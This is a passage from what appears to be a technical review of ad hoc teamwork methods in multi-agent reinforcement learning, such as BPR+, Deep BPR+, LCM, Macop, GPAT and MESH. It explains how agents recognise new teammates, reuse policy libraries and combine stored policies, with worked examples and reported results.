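| C | Two, the same in both games | 13 | 22 |

Two people who each choose at random between two good buttons will match half the time, which is 11 or 12 pairs out of 23. The pairs did about that well in situation B, even in the second game, when they had already played together. In situation C they also did about that well at first, but by their fifth try in the first game, 22 of the pairs had settled on the same button, and 21 of those pressed it again on their first try in the second game.

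The results for situation A support keeping a task module. Where the rules leave only one good choice, strangers almost always coordinate at once, so an agent that knows the task can do the same without knowing its partner. The results for situations B and C show how narrow a convention can be. In five tries together, pairs formed a habit that carried over to the same choice but did not noticeably help them with a different one.

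The study tested people with the same partner on a new task, whereas an ad hoc agent faces a new partner on the same task. Participants also played with other people, not with the agent. Shih and colleagues built simulated partners from the participants' recorded choices, and their agent again did best with these. But a real person might adapt to the agent while it adapts to them, and a simulated partner built from past choices cannot.

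### Learning the task alone first

If knowledge of the task can be separated from knowledge of partners, an agent might learn the task without a partner. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) start most of their agents this way in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*. In their simulated moon landing, the agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone.

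The agent first learns to fly alone, controlling all the thrusters. The researchers then copy its recurrent layer, which serves as its memory, and the layers that process the state of the craft into a new agent. They discard the layer that chooses actions, because the new agent only switches the main engine on or off. The new agent receives the same eight physical readings as the solo agent, plus a ninth input for its partner's latest action. The weights for the eight readings come from the solo agent, and those for the ninth input start at random.

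The agent then trains with 45 partners whose weights are fixed. The agent's copied weights are meant to give it a working knowledge of flight, so that it can spend this stage learning to cooperate. To make the partners more like people, Simmons and colleagues slowed their reactions and made their perception less precise, each to a different degree. Unlike OTLPP, the agent doesn't keep training when it meets a new teammate.

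Simmons and colleagues keep a different part of the old network than Shih and colleagues do. The task module in Shih and colleagues' work passes on its preferences among actions, which make sense only if the new agent has the same actions to choose from. Simmons and colleagues keep the internal description of the situation and relearn which actions to take. The new agent can therefore have a different role, but the description may still reflect the old one, in which a solo pilot could correct a tilt at once. The new agent has to judge whether its partner will correct it.

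The experiment compared four methods of training an agent. Three used the copied weights and differed in how the researchers generated the training partners. In the fourth, the agent and a partner took turns training from scratch. The researchers then paired every agent with four groups of partners, almost all of which it had never met. The three methods that used copied weights produced average scores of 250.8, 251.7 and 244.4, compared with 227.7 for training from scratch.

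The copied weights may not be what caused the gap of about 17 to 24 points, because the fourth kind of agent differed in other ways that could also explain its lower score. It trained with one partner instead of 45, and that partner was learning at the same time, which encourages private conventions that no stranger would know. It also had less practice at flying, since the others had learned to fly solo before training with partners. Simmons and colleagues designed the comparison to test how to generate partners, so it was reasonable to give the same head start to all the methods that train against fixed partners.

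The researchers' remark about preparing some of the training partners is more direct evidence of a head start. They needed side-thruster partners at different skill levels and planned to save copies at several stages of training. When they started the partners from weights already trained on the task, the learning curve was flat, so there were no intermediate stages to save. When both players trained together from scratch, they crashed too often to recover. The researchers solved the problem by pairing untrained side-thruster partners with skilled main-engine agents that kept the craft in the air.

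This suggests that copying the weights greatly reduces the training needed, but it doesn't show by how much, or whether the copied weights eventually improve cooperation with strangers. To find out, the researchers could train two sets of agents with the same 45 partners, one set with copied weights and one without, and give the second set extra training equal to the time the first spent flying alone. They plan to test their four existing kinds of agent with 100 people, which will show how well each kind cooperates with humans but won't isolate the effect of the copied weights.

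## Noticing that a teammate is new and adding it to the library

Most of the agents described so far cannot tell whether their teammate is new. They assign each library entry a probability, and because these probabilities always sum to one, they show how well each entry fits relative to the others but not whether all of them fit badly. To learn a new entry only when needed, an agent has to judge each existing entry separately, by how well that entry predicts either the teammate's moves or the team's score.

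### Testing a model against the teammate's moves

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes the statistical test mentioned earlier, which they first presented in 2015. The test compares the teammate's actual moves with those the model would have produced. If the model is correct, any differences should be due to chance.

At each step, the agent records the teammate's real move and draws an imaginary one from the model's probabilities for the same situation. It then scores both sequences by how well they agree with the model. The test statistic is the difference between the two scores, averaged over the t steps so far:

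T = (1/t) · Σ [score(real moves up to step τ) − score(imaginary moves up to step τ)]

To estimate how much T varies by chance when the model is correct, the agent draws more imaginary sequences from the model and calculates T for each against the first imaginary one. Early in play these values can be lopsided, so the agent fits them with a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. It divides the curve's height at the observed T by its height at the peak, and rejects the model if the result is below 0.01. On a symmetrical bell curve, that happens about three standard deviations from the peak, so a correct model would be rejected at any given step roughly one time in 400.

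For example, a model of a predator in pursuit might give one move a probability of 0.8 and each of the other four 0.05. One of the scores that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use is the probability of the chosen move divided by the probability of the most likely move, averaged over the steps. A teammate that follows the model scores about 0.81, while one that makes the predicted move only 30% of the time scores about 0.34. Over 100 steps, chance typically shifts the score of a teammate that follows the model by only 0.04, so an agent that sees a score near 0.34 can safely reject the model, even if it had assigned that model a probability close to 1.

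Albrecht and Ramamoorthy combine several scores because each one misses some errors. A model that treats all five moves as equally likely gets the highest possible result on the score just described, whatever the teammate does. Another score compares how often the teammate made each move overall with how often the model expected it, which reveals the error if the teammate always goes left. But this score cannot distinguish between two behaviours that both use every move equally often in the long run.

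They first tried the test on 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps, in which each player's action probabilities changed at random from step to step. The agent's model was correct in half of them. With suitable scores, the test was often right at close to 100% of steps, even with 20 possible actions. Fifty imaginary sequences were enough, and each step took less than ten milliseconds to compute.

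The results were worse in 78 two-player matrix games where the players reacted to each other. Correct models generally passed, but the test often failed to reject wrong ones. The test can only use situations that the agent's own moves bring about, so a model that is wrong only about other situations looks correct. Detection improved significantly when the agent moved at random, especially against players that followed decision trees. A rescue robot that moved at random to test its partner would lose time.

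These experiments did not measure team scores, and the agent may not need a new policy just because the test rejects a model. The decision trees that PLASTIC-Model learns from past teammates are never exactly right, so with enough steps the test would probably reject even the entry for a known teammate. At the fork in the corridor, the test would reject the model of past partner B because it mispredicts the new teammate's first 19 moves, even though the policy for B is the one that works.

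### Testing a policy against its expected score

An agent can avoid this problem by judging the entries in its library by the scores they lead to. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) introduces a method of this kind, BPR, for tasks too short to learn from scratch. One example is a museum display that has to adjust to each visitor's gestures before the visitor gives up. Working with a particular partner can also count as a task, because a partner whose behavior doesn't change is part of the environment.

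Beforehand, the agent plays every policy in its library with every past partner and records how the scores are distributed. After each game with the current partner, it applies Bayes' rule:

new belief in partner τ ∝ P(score | τ, policy played) × old belief in τ

If the policy for partner A usually earns 9 points with A and 3 with B, a score of 3 suggests that the current partner is B. The agent can then switch to the policy for B without having tried it, whereas the bandit in the soccer experiments had to try each policy to learn anything about it.

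The agent must also choose which policy to play while it is unsure. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* offers several rules, and *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018), which extends the method to competitive games, uses the one that had performed best. Under this rule, the agent calculates the highest average score it can expect given its belief, then plays the policy most likely to beat that score. It will therefore sometimes try a policy that might score very well instead of one that reliably scores decently.

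The preparation can require many games. For its version of BPR, *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (2022) ran each policy 100 times on each task. At that rate, a library of 29 partners would need 29 × 29 × 100 = 84,100 games.

Rosman and colleagues measure success against the best policy in the library, so they measure only selection loss. If the best policy in the library earns 7 points and the best response would earn 9, an agent that settles on the 7-point policy has made no mistake by this standard, and it never looks for anything better.

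In *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016) removed this limit with BPR+. For each library entry, the agent averages the probabilities that the entry gave to the last n rewards. If the average is below a threshold ρ for every entry, the agent concludes that it faces a new opponent. It then explores, for instance by playing at random, while counting how the opponent responds, and uses those counts to calculate the best response. To complete its records, it simulates the old policies against the new opponent and the new policy against the old opponents instead of playing those games.

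The tests used opponents, not teammates, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns nothing. The agent's library began with two strategies, one of them tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. At round 100, the opponent switched to Bully, a strategy that wasn't in the library and always defects. The agent had learned the best response by about round 160. When Bully returned at round 300, the agent selected that response within about three rounds.

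In games of 2,000 rounds, where the agent started with an empty library, BPR+ averaged 2.17 points a round. An earlier method by some of the same researchers averaged 2.11, and an agent that always knew the opponent's strategy averaged 2.32.

### Adding evidence from behaviour

An agent can't always tell partners apart by its scores, particularly in cooperative tasks. If every mismatch between policy and partner scores zero, a failure rules out only the partner the policy was meant for, so the agent may have to try its policies one by one.

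Zheng, Meng and colleagues, in *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* (2018), therefore combined scores with observed moves. Their algorithm, Deep BPR+, trains a small network to imitate the other agent's recent moves, then measures how far its predictions diverge from those of the stored models. The closer the match with partner τ, the larger the factor p(τ) in the belief update:

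new belief in τ ∝ p(τ) × P(score | τ, policy played) × old belief in τ

Deep BPR+ also gives the agent a better start with a new partner. BPR+ learns each new policy from scratch, whereas Deep BPR+ merges the library into one network by *distillation*, which trains a network to reproduce the outputs of several others. The merged network has shared early layers and separate final layers for each response policy. For a new partner, the agent connects the shared layers to untrained final layers, so it copies general features without the habits it formed with any one partner. Once it has learned the new policy, it distils the library again. The old network can generate the training examples, so the agent need not store them.

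Zheng and colleagues call any other agent an "opponent", but two of their three test games were cooperative. In one, two agents had to cross a grid to separate goals without colliding, and in the other they had to reach the same goal. The third was a competitive soccer game on a five-by-five grid. The other agent switched among five or six fixed policies, and Deep BPR+ identified the current one more accurately than BPR+, especially when the agent switched often.

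They then withheld two of the policies from the agent's library. The agent learned to respond to these two faster when it started from the distilled network than from scratch. The distilled network was also a better starting point than the early layers of a single past policy. Occasionally a single policy worked about as well, but other policies led the agent to explore in the wrong direction. This suggests that an agent that copies from one past partner, as OTLPP does, can lose a lot by choosing the wrong one.

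However, Deep BPR+ uses the other agent's moves only to choose among known partners. To decide whether a partner is new, it relies on the same average of reward probabilities as BPR+, so it can miss a teammate who is obviously new. Suppose the agent has ten policies, every mismatch scores zero, and all ten policies fail in turn with a new teammate. Each library entry predicted nine of those failures, because its own partner would also have failed with nine of the ten policies. Its average is therefore about 0.9, above the threshold of 0.8 that BPR+ used, and the agent does not recognise the teammate as new. If the agent instead rejected any entry that failed to predict even one result, it would reject all ten. The problem was probably milder in the games that Zheng and colleagues used, where some failures earned partial rewards or penalties, which gave the agent more information.

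### False alarms and missed novelty

An agent may mistake a known teammate for a new one and start learning needlessly, or it may fail to notice that a teammate is new and keep playing a bad policy. Changing the threshold for treating a teammate as new usually makes one error less common and the other more common.

The threshold is sensitive, as the beam example shows. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues set ρ at 0.8 and n at 7 for a game in which the players' moves fully determine the rewards. Suppose a rescue robot keeps pushing the beam and has entries for two partners, one that pushes nine times in ten and one that pushes twice in ten. With the helpful partner, each success has a probability of 0.9 under the correct entry, and each failure 0.1. A single failure in seven attempts lowers the average to 0.79, just below ρ. Since 52% of runs of seven contain at least one failure, the robot would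 mistake its old partner for a new one about half the time. BPR+ took about 60 rounds to detect and learn an unknown strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, so a false alarm could waste many rounds.

With a threshold of 0.5, the robot would never raise a false alarm, but it would never notice a new partner either, because a run with up to three failures fits the helpful entry well enough and a run with four or more fits the unhelpful one. The robot loses little by failing to notice a partner that pushes six times in ten, since pushing with that partner earns 6 points on average and clearing rubble earns 5. At the fork, where the wrong policy always fails, the robot could lose its entire score by failing to notice a new partner.

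An agent's own policy can also keep it from noticing a new teammate. A robot that clears rubble alone earns 5 points whoever its partner is, so its score stays the same when a helpful partner replaces an unhelpful one. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues encountered this problem when an opponent switched from Bully to tit-for-tat halfway through 100 rounds. The agent was defecting in response to Bully, and tit-for-tat defected in return, so the agent couldn't tell the two opponents apart. It averaged 0.99 points a round, compared with 2.0 for an agent that knew about the switch. When it occasionally tried other actions, its average rose to 1.67. With other switches, this exploration lowered its average by at most 0.05 points a round.

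DriftER, a related method, uses a rise in prediction errors to detect that an opponent has switched strategies. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents*, prove that it detects switches with high probability. But *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that DriftER assumes the opponent stays the same while the agent learns a model of it. BPR+ and Deep BPR+ make the same assumption. If a teammate changed its behaviour during that time, the agent might add an entry to its library that described neither the old behaviour nor the new one.

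### Falling back on a safe policy

An agent that has rejected all its entries still has to act while it learns. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest a default plan such as a *maximin* strategy, which makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. Chakraborty and Stone (2013), in *Cooperating with a Markovian Ad Hoc Teammate*, built a fallback of this kind into an algorithm called LCM, for two teammates who repeatedly play a matrix game with a shared reward. The fallback guarantees the game's *security value*:

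SV = max over the agent's policies of [min over the teammate's policies of the expected reward]

In the beam example, the security value is 5, because clearing rubble earns 5 points whatever the teammate does. In a game where two players each choose heads or tails and score a point if they match, the security value is 0.5, which the agent can secure by tossing a coin.

LCM learns a model of its teammate instead of using a library. It starts with an ordered list of features that may determine the teammate's choices, such as both players' last moves, then the moves before those. It learns one model from the first feature, another from the first two, and so on, and picks the smallest model whose predictions agree closely enough with those of the larger ones. From time to time, it restarts with a longer planning horizon and a smaller tolerance, ε. Before each restart, it checks its average score.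 If this is more than ε below the security value, it plays the safe policy until the average recovers. The agent therefore responds to a poor score without working out what is wrong with its model.

Chakraborty and Stone prove that LCM comes close to the best response if the listed features determine the teammate's behaviour. With any other teammate, its average score eventually stays within 2ε of the security value. Their bound on the learning time grows with 1/ε⁷, so halving ε multiplies the bound by at least 128. They report no experiments.

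The security value may also be a poor target, since it assumes that the teammate behaves as badly as possible, which is unlikely if the two share a goal. If a new partner pushes eight times in ten, the safe policy earns 5 points when pushing would earn 8. In soccer, a bad enough teammate could ruin almost any attack, so the guarantee would be worth little. A policy that did reasonably well with every past partner might be a better fallback, though it would offer no guarantee with a new one.

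### Revising simple models from few examples

The faster the agent learns a new model, the less time it needs its fallback. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2022), in *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, keep their models small for this reason. They tested their agent in Fort Attack, a simulated game in which three guards, including the ad hoc agent, defend a fort against three attackers. The agent reasons with hand-written rules (for example, that players can shoot only within a certain range) and uses small decision trees to predict what the other players will do.

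The agent can track how often each stored model correctly predicts the teammate's moves. If every model's accuracy falls below a threshold, the agent may need to learn a new one. This is simpler than Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test, but a single threshold may not suit every model. On fresh examples, the trees predicted three types of player correctly 85% to 87% of the time and a fourth only 60% of the time. With a threshold of 70%, the agent would reject its model of the fourth type even when the teammate was of that type.

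Dodampegama and Sridharan trained the trees on 10,000 examples from players with hand-written strategies. The ad hoc agent then played in games where the other guards and the attackers followed one of four unfamiliar strategies. In the hardest case, where some attackers drew the guards out while others waited for a chance to reach the fort, the guards won 16% of games with the agent and 7% without it. Each figure comes from 100 games, so the difference is only about two standard errors. The guards also won significantly more often in the other three cases.

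The agent shot more accurately than GPL in three of the four cases and about as accurately in the fourth. GPL is an ad hoc teamwork method based on graph neural networks, and it had trained for 9.6 million steps.

It is unclear how much model revision contributed to these results. The rise from 7% to 16% comes from a comparison with a team that had no ad hoc agent, so the hand-written rules and the planning may account for most of it. Dodampegama and Sridharan could have isolated the effect of revision by running the same agent with its models frozen. The agent also faced new teammates and new opponents together, so better predictions of the attackers alone might have helped it win.

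### Learning new partners without forgetting old ones

A library that stores every policy separately keeps its old entries intact, but it grows with each new partner. *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling* (2021) criticises such libraries as inefficient in storage and time, and favours one general model. But a single network may overwrite what it learned about earlier partners as it trains with the latest one, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

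*Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (2021) introduced Lifelong Hanabi, a benchmark for this problem. An agent trains with one Hanabi partner after another, and researchers periodically test it with all of them to see what it has retained. They then test it with partners it has never met. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) proposes measuring how efficiently a Hanabi agent improves with unfamiliar partners, as well as how well it plays with them at first.

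Macop, an algorithm that Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, introduced, is a compromise between a library and a single network. All its policies share their early layers, and each has its own output layers, or *head*. For each new teammate, Macop trains a new head and compares its score with those of the existing heads. It keeps the new head only if

(score of new head − best score of an old head) / best score of an old head ≥ λ

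where λ is a threshold that the designer sets. If the new head earns 9 points and the best old one 7, the improvement is 29%. The numerator is an estimate of the coverage loss, which Macop can make because it has time during training to learn a response to each teammate. To limit forgetting, it also penalises changes that move the shared layers away from the copies it saved after training earlier heads.

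Macop generates its own training teammates, which it trains to score well with a suitable partner but badly with the current agent. It stops when new teammates already cooperate well with the agent. In one game with three prey, the first four teammates hunted only two of them. A later teammate learned to hunt the third, and the agent needed a new head to cooperate with it. By the end, Macop had generated 28 teammates but kept only ten heads, so most teammates did not need their own head.

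Yuan and colleagues also used four methods to train agents on a fixed sequence of teammates. They measured forgetting as the average change in an agent's score with earlier teammates after it trained with later ones. Fine-tuning continues to train the whole network. EWC limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier teammates, and CLEAR replays stored data from them.

| Method | Foraging | Predator and prey | Navigation | StarCraft combat |
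|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macop | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| CLEAR | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.16 | −0.50 |
| EWC | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.20 | −1.02 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.31 | −1.24 |

Macop forgot almost nothing, but training with earlier teammates did little to help it with new ones. Compared with a network trained from scratch with the same teammate, it gained 0.07 in foraging, 0.10 in navigation and 0.07 in StarCraft, and lost 0.16 in the predator game. None of these differences clearly exceeds the variation between training runs.

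After training, Macop adds no more heads. When paired with an unknown teammate, it plays a few games with each head and keeps the one that scores best. Across eight scenarios, Macop scored 60% higher on average than fine-tuning, while the best rival that trained with a fixed population of teammates scored 42% higher than fine-tuning. Macop's gain depended on how it chose the head, since a version that picked one at random did no better than fine-tuning. The test teammates came from the training populations of all the methods, so Macop had already trained with some of them. If none of its heads suited a teammate, Macop could still only use the best of those it had.

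## Combining library policies step by step without new learning

With an unknown teammate, Macop tries its heads and then keeps using one. But working with a new teammate may require part of one policy and part of another. GPAT (Generalized Policy improvement for Ad hoc Teaming) can switch between stored policies at every step, comparing how much reward each could still earn from the current state. It doesn't try to identify its teammate, and it learns nothing during play. Nigam and colleagues released GPAT in October 2025, and it appeared at the AAMAS conference in May 2026.

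### Taking the highest value from any policy

For each stored policy i, the agent has action values Qᵢ(s, a). It chooses

action = argmax over a of [max over i of Qᵢ(s, a)]

For each action, the agent finds the highest value that any policy gives it, then takes the action for which that value is highest.

Suppose a red object lies two moves to the east and an orange one four moves to the west. Each is worth 1 point, and γ is 0.95. Policy 1 collects only red objects and policy 2 only orange ones, because the past teammates took the rest. Moving east is worth 0.95 under policy 1, and moving west is worth 0.86 under policy 2, so the agent goes east and takes the red object. No red objects remain, so the value under policy 1 is now 0. The orange object is six moves away and worth 0.77 under policy 2, so the agent turns back for it. The agent earns 0.95 + 0.95⁷ = 1.65 points in total, compared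 with 0.95 if it had followed only policy 1 and 0.86 if it had followed only policy 2.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call this rule *generalized policy improvement*. They prove that if the values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy, whatever the starting state. If the agent uses the rule once and then follows the policy that gave the highest value, it does at least as well as with any single stored policy, because it picked the highest value available. For the same reason, using the rule again at each later step can only help. If no single policy is best everywhere, the combination can be strictly better than all of them.

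### Why a new teammate removes the guarantee

Barreto and colleagues designed the method for an agent whose goals change while its surroundings stay the same. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the numbers of red, orange and yellow objects collected at each step. For each policy, the agent stores the discounted future total it expects for each feature. These totals are the policy's *successor features*, and multiplying them by the weights gives the action values. If red objects become worthless, the agent changes one weight and immediately has correct values for every stored policy.

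A new teammate instead changes the dynamics but not the reward. The stored successor features still describe play with the old teammate. To correct them, the agent would have to play each policy with the new teammate for many steps, which GPAT is meant to avoid.

If every stored value is within ε of the true one, the theorem guarantees that the combined policy falls short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε / (1 − γ). Nigam and colleagues set γ at 0.95, which makes this 40ε. By the earlier calculation for similar teammates, ε can be as large as δR / (1 − γ)² when their action probabilities differ by at most δ in any state. If R is 1, the possible shortfall reaches 20, the highest possible score, when δ is 0.00125, or an eighth of a percentage point. The new teammate would also have to be this close to every past teammate, because a single value that is too high can mislead the agent,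 and no teammate can be that close to everyone in a varied library.

In *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments*, Abdolshah, Le and colleagues (2021) warn that ignoring a change in dynamics can cause negative transfer. Their own bound on the loss also grows with the difference in dynamics. They treat the old successor features as noisy measurements of the new ones and correct them with data from the new environment, but an agent that has just met its teammate has no such data.

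The foraging example shows how an outdated value can mislead the agent. The agent learned policy 1 with a teammate that collected the orange objects, and the team was rewarded for those too. Suppose the agent has just taken the red object, and the new teammate is standing next to the orange one. The old teammate would have picked it up on the next move, so policy 1 gives every action a value of 1, while policy 2 gives the walk to the orange object only 0.77. The agent follows the higher value, so it has no reason to fetch the orange object. If the new teammate collects only yellow objects and stays where it is, the same thing happens at the next step.

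### Difference rewards

GPAT therefore uses values based on the agent's own contribution. The *difference reward* is the team's reward minus what it would have been on average if the agent had acted otherwise and its teammates had done the same:

Δr = r(s, a, b) − average over a′ of r(s, a′, b)

Here b is the teammates' action and a′ runs over all the agent's possible actions. If the teammate picks up an object, the team earns 1 point whatever the agent does, so the difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If the agent picks it up with the only one of its four moves that earns the point, the average reward over the four is 0.25 and the difference reward is 0.75. The average gives all actions equal weight because the stored policies are deterministic, and averaging over a policy that always makes the same move would always give a difference of zero.

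In the example, policy 1's value falls from 1 to 0 once the red object is gone, because only the teammate would have earned the remaining point. Policy 2's value becomes 0.75 × 0.77 = 0.58, and the agent fetches the orange object.

During training, the agent first learns a response policy and its successor features with each past team. It then plays ten more episodes with each team, calculates the difference rewards, and finds the feature weights that best reproduce them. Calculating the difference rewards requires knowing the past teammates' actions and the reward that each untried action would have earned, which is easy in a simulator but harder with real partners.

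In the foraging tests, the features record an object's colour but not who collected it. The fitted weights will therefore be high for colours the agent usually collected when paired with a past teammate, and near zero for colours it left to that teammate. This works well when teammates specialise by colour. If the agent and its teammate had each collected half of the red objects, the weight for red would be in between, and the values would still include some of the teammate's work.

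Nigam and colleagues state that improvement is still not guaranteed, because the values are still based on the old teammates' behaviour. Difference rewards remove the points that a teammate would have earned alone, but not the effect of its help with joint work. In the beam example, clearing rubble earns 5 points, while pushing averages 9 with a helpful partner and 2 with an unhelpful one. With the helpful partner, the two actions average 7, so the difference reward is 2 for pushing and −2 for clearing. With the unhelpful partner, they average 3.5, so it is −1.5 for pushing and 1.5 for clearing. An agent with both entries takes each action's value from whichever past partner makes it highest. It therefore compares 2 for pushing with 1.5 for clearing, and pushes with every partner, even the unhelpful one that is already in its library.

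### Tests in three games and on robots

In each game, the agent had policies from two past teams, each trained for 2.5 million steps, and then played with a new team. Three of the tests used a foraging game on an 8 by 8 grid, where the agent and one teammate collect red, orange and yellow objects worth a point each. Nigam and colleagues trained the teammates to prefer certain colours.

| Foraging test | Policy 1 collects | Policy 2 collects | New teammate collects | Left for the agent |
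|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orange, yellow | Red, yellow | Yellow | Red, orange |
| 2 | Red | Orange | Yellow | Red, orange |
| 3 | Red | Orange | Red, orange | Yellow |

In the predator game, three predators hunt four prey on a 13 by 13 grid, and some prey take two predators to catch. One stored policy targets the two prey on the right, and the other targets the two on the left. With the new teammates, the agent should target the top-left and bottom-right prey. In Overcooked, the soup needs an onion and a tomato. One stored policy adds tomatoes and the other adds onions, and both policies also finish and serve the soup. The new teammate prefers to handle dishes, so the agent has to add both ingredients.

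Nigam and colleagues compared GPAT with three alternatives. "Best single policy", their stand-in for PLASTIC, always plays the stored policy that scores highest with the new teammate, as if the agent had already identified that policy. "One policy for all" is a single policy trained with both past teams for as many steps as the whole library. "Even mixture" averages the two stored policies' action probabilities. The table gives each score as a percentage of the score of an agent trained with the new teammate, which approximates the best response.

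| Agent | Foraging 1 | Foraging 2 | Foraging 3 | Predators | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAT | 95.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 | 86.5 | 35.9 |
| Best single policy | 79.6 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 82.3 | 1.6 |
| One policy for all | 74.2 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 5.4 |
| Even mixture | 57.5 | 67.9 | 73.3 | 61.6 | 0.0 |

The second row is a rare direct estimate of the coverage loss, because it involves no mistake in choosing a policy. The loss was about 18% to 23% in foraging and the predator game, and 98% in Overcooked, where an agent that adds only one ingredient can't make the soup. GPAT recovered about 80% of this loss in the first foraging test, 76% in the second, 35% in Overcooked and 24% in the predator game.

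In Overcooked, a complete soup is worth 34 points. GPAT averaged 218, or about six soups, and the agent trained with the new teammate averaged 608, or about 18. Nigam and colleagues suggest that the gap is wide because the steps must happen in the right order.

The policy trained with both teams scored only 33 in Overcooked, though it had played optimally with its training teammates. It added too few onions and tomatoes, probably because it had overfitted to those two partners. Methods that train one robust policy normally use a much larger and more varied set of partners, so this result is weak evidence of how GPAT compares with them at their best.

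The tests also favoured GPAT because, in all but the third foraging test, the researchers designed the new teammate so that the right response combined skills from the two stored policies. The results show that GPAT can find such a combination without being given it in advance, but they don't show how often a real library would contain the right skills.

### What difference rewards contributed

Nigam and colleagues also ran GPAT with ordinary team rewards, though only in foraging.

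| Foraging test | GPAT | Without difference rewards | Best single policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.76 | 7.07 | 6.44 |
| 2 | 7.64 | 6.63 | 6.24 |
| 3 | 5.64 | 6.21 | 6.24 |

In the first two tests, switching between policies helped even with team rewards, and difference rewards at least doubled the gain. In the second test, GPAT used its two policies almost equally with difference rewards, but used the policy for red objects 72% of the time without them.

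At one point in that test, all the red objects were gone, so the agent should have switched to orange. With team rewards, the policy for red still had the higher value, 0.72 to 0.32, scaled by each method's maximum. With difference rewards, the policy for orange was higher, 0.56 to 0.30. For another state, the researchers compared the agent's values across the grid with those of the agent trained with the new teammate. The average error was 32.0% with team rewards and 18.1% with difference rewards.

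In the third test, GPAT scored lower than one of its own stored policies, which the theorem rules out when the stored values are correct. Neither stored policy had learned to collect yellow objects. Nigam and colleagues attribute the low score to errors in the stored values, which sometimes led the agent to pick the worse policy. Difference rewards seem to have made the problem worse. Both past teammates had collected the yellow objects, so the fitted weights would have given those objects almost no value, although collecting them was now the agent's job. Team rewards still counted them.

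A version that learned the difference-reward values directly, instead of fitting weights to features, scored 6.28 in the third test, slightly above the best single policy. But it scored lower than the standard version in the first two tests, and it needed 2,500 episodes to learn the values, while the standard version needed ten. The researchers suspect that its noisier choices helped when no stored skill was useful.

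Two open questions matter more for real teams. One is whether difference rewards help with joint work, since they still depend on the old teammate's help. The predator game included prey that two predators must catch together, but the researchers did not run it without difference rewards, so it does not settle the question. The other is how well the method works with a larger library, since every test used only two policies. Taking a maximum favours values that are too high by chance, and a larger library gives more chances for such errors. If the errors were independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest of two would average 0.56 and the largest of 29 about 2.0.

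Nigam and colleagues also ran the first two foraging tests on a pair of small wheeled robots in a 12-foot-square arena. The agent's robot collected the red and orange objects and its teammate collected the yellow ones, as intended. This shows that the method can control real machines. Because cameras tracked both robots precisely, it doesn't show whether the method can cope with poor information about where its teammate is. The researchers report no scores for the robots.

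### Mixing policies by belief

Other agents also use several policies at once but weight them by belief, as AATEAM does in soccer. The even mixture in these tests simplifies MESH, which Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) developed in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching* for playing Overcooked with people. They grouped recorded games between pairs of people by the order in which the players did their tasks, and trained one policy for each group. During play, the agent multiplies each policy's action probabilities by that policy's weight wₖ, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

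To set the weights, the agent uses each policy to predict what its partner will do. The error is the probability of the policy's favourite move minus the probability of the move the partner actually made. The agent adds up each policy's errors, counting recent ones more heavily, and divides by the total for all K policies to get that policy's share of the error, dₖ. The weights are then

wₖ = (1 − dₖ) / (K − 1)

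With two policies, a weight can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but with five, a policy's weight can't exceed 1/4, even if the other four predict the partner very badly. That is barely more than the 1/5 each policy starts with. In a large library, the mixture therefore stays close to even.

Nigam and colleagues kept the weights equal because their agent was not allowed to learn about its teammate during play. The original MESH could have shifted most of its weight to the better of the two policies, so the low scores in the last row of the table don't show that mixing policies by belief fails.

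Belief weights do have a weakness that GPAT avoids, which is that they reflect how the partner has behaved, not which policy is useful now. In the foraging example, policy 1 would keep its weight after the red object was gone, and its preferences could override policy 2's move towards the orange one. GPAT would ignore policy 1 at that point because following it would earn no more reward.

Zhao and colleagues tested MESH with 125 people, whereas GPAT's designers have not tested GPAT with people. Each person played one-minute rounds in five kitchens, once with MESH and once with an agent trained with a single model of human play. Teams with MESH served significantly more orders in two kitchens, with no significant difference in the other three. MESH spent less time idle in all five. People preferred MESH in one kitchen and the other agent in another, and had no clear preference in the remaining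 three.

The study didn't compare MESH with an even mixture of the same policies, so it doesn't show how much the belief contributed. MESH also assumes the agent should follow the same strategy as its partner, but when Zhao and colleagues paired their policies with one another in simulation, some matching pairs did worse than mismatched ones.

### What each method has to observe

With a new teammate, GPAT needs only the current state, including the positions of the teammate and any objects. MESH also needs to see the teammate's actions, and ATPO can work with partial observations but needs a history of them. GPAT can therefore act sensibly from the first move, before the other agents have any evidence about their teammate.

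The disadvantage is that GPAT ignores a teammate's past behavior, which would help it later. It treats two teammates in the same position alike, even if they have behaved differently so far. In the beam example, it would keep pushing with the unhelpful partner after a hundred failures, while an agent with a belief about its partner would soon start to clear rubble.

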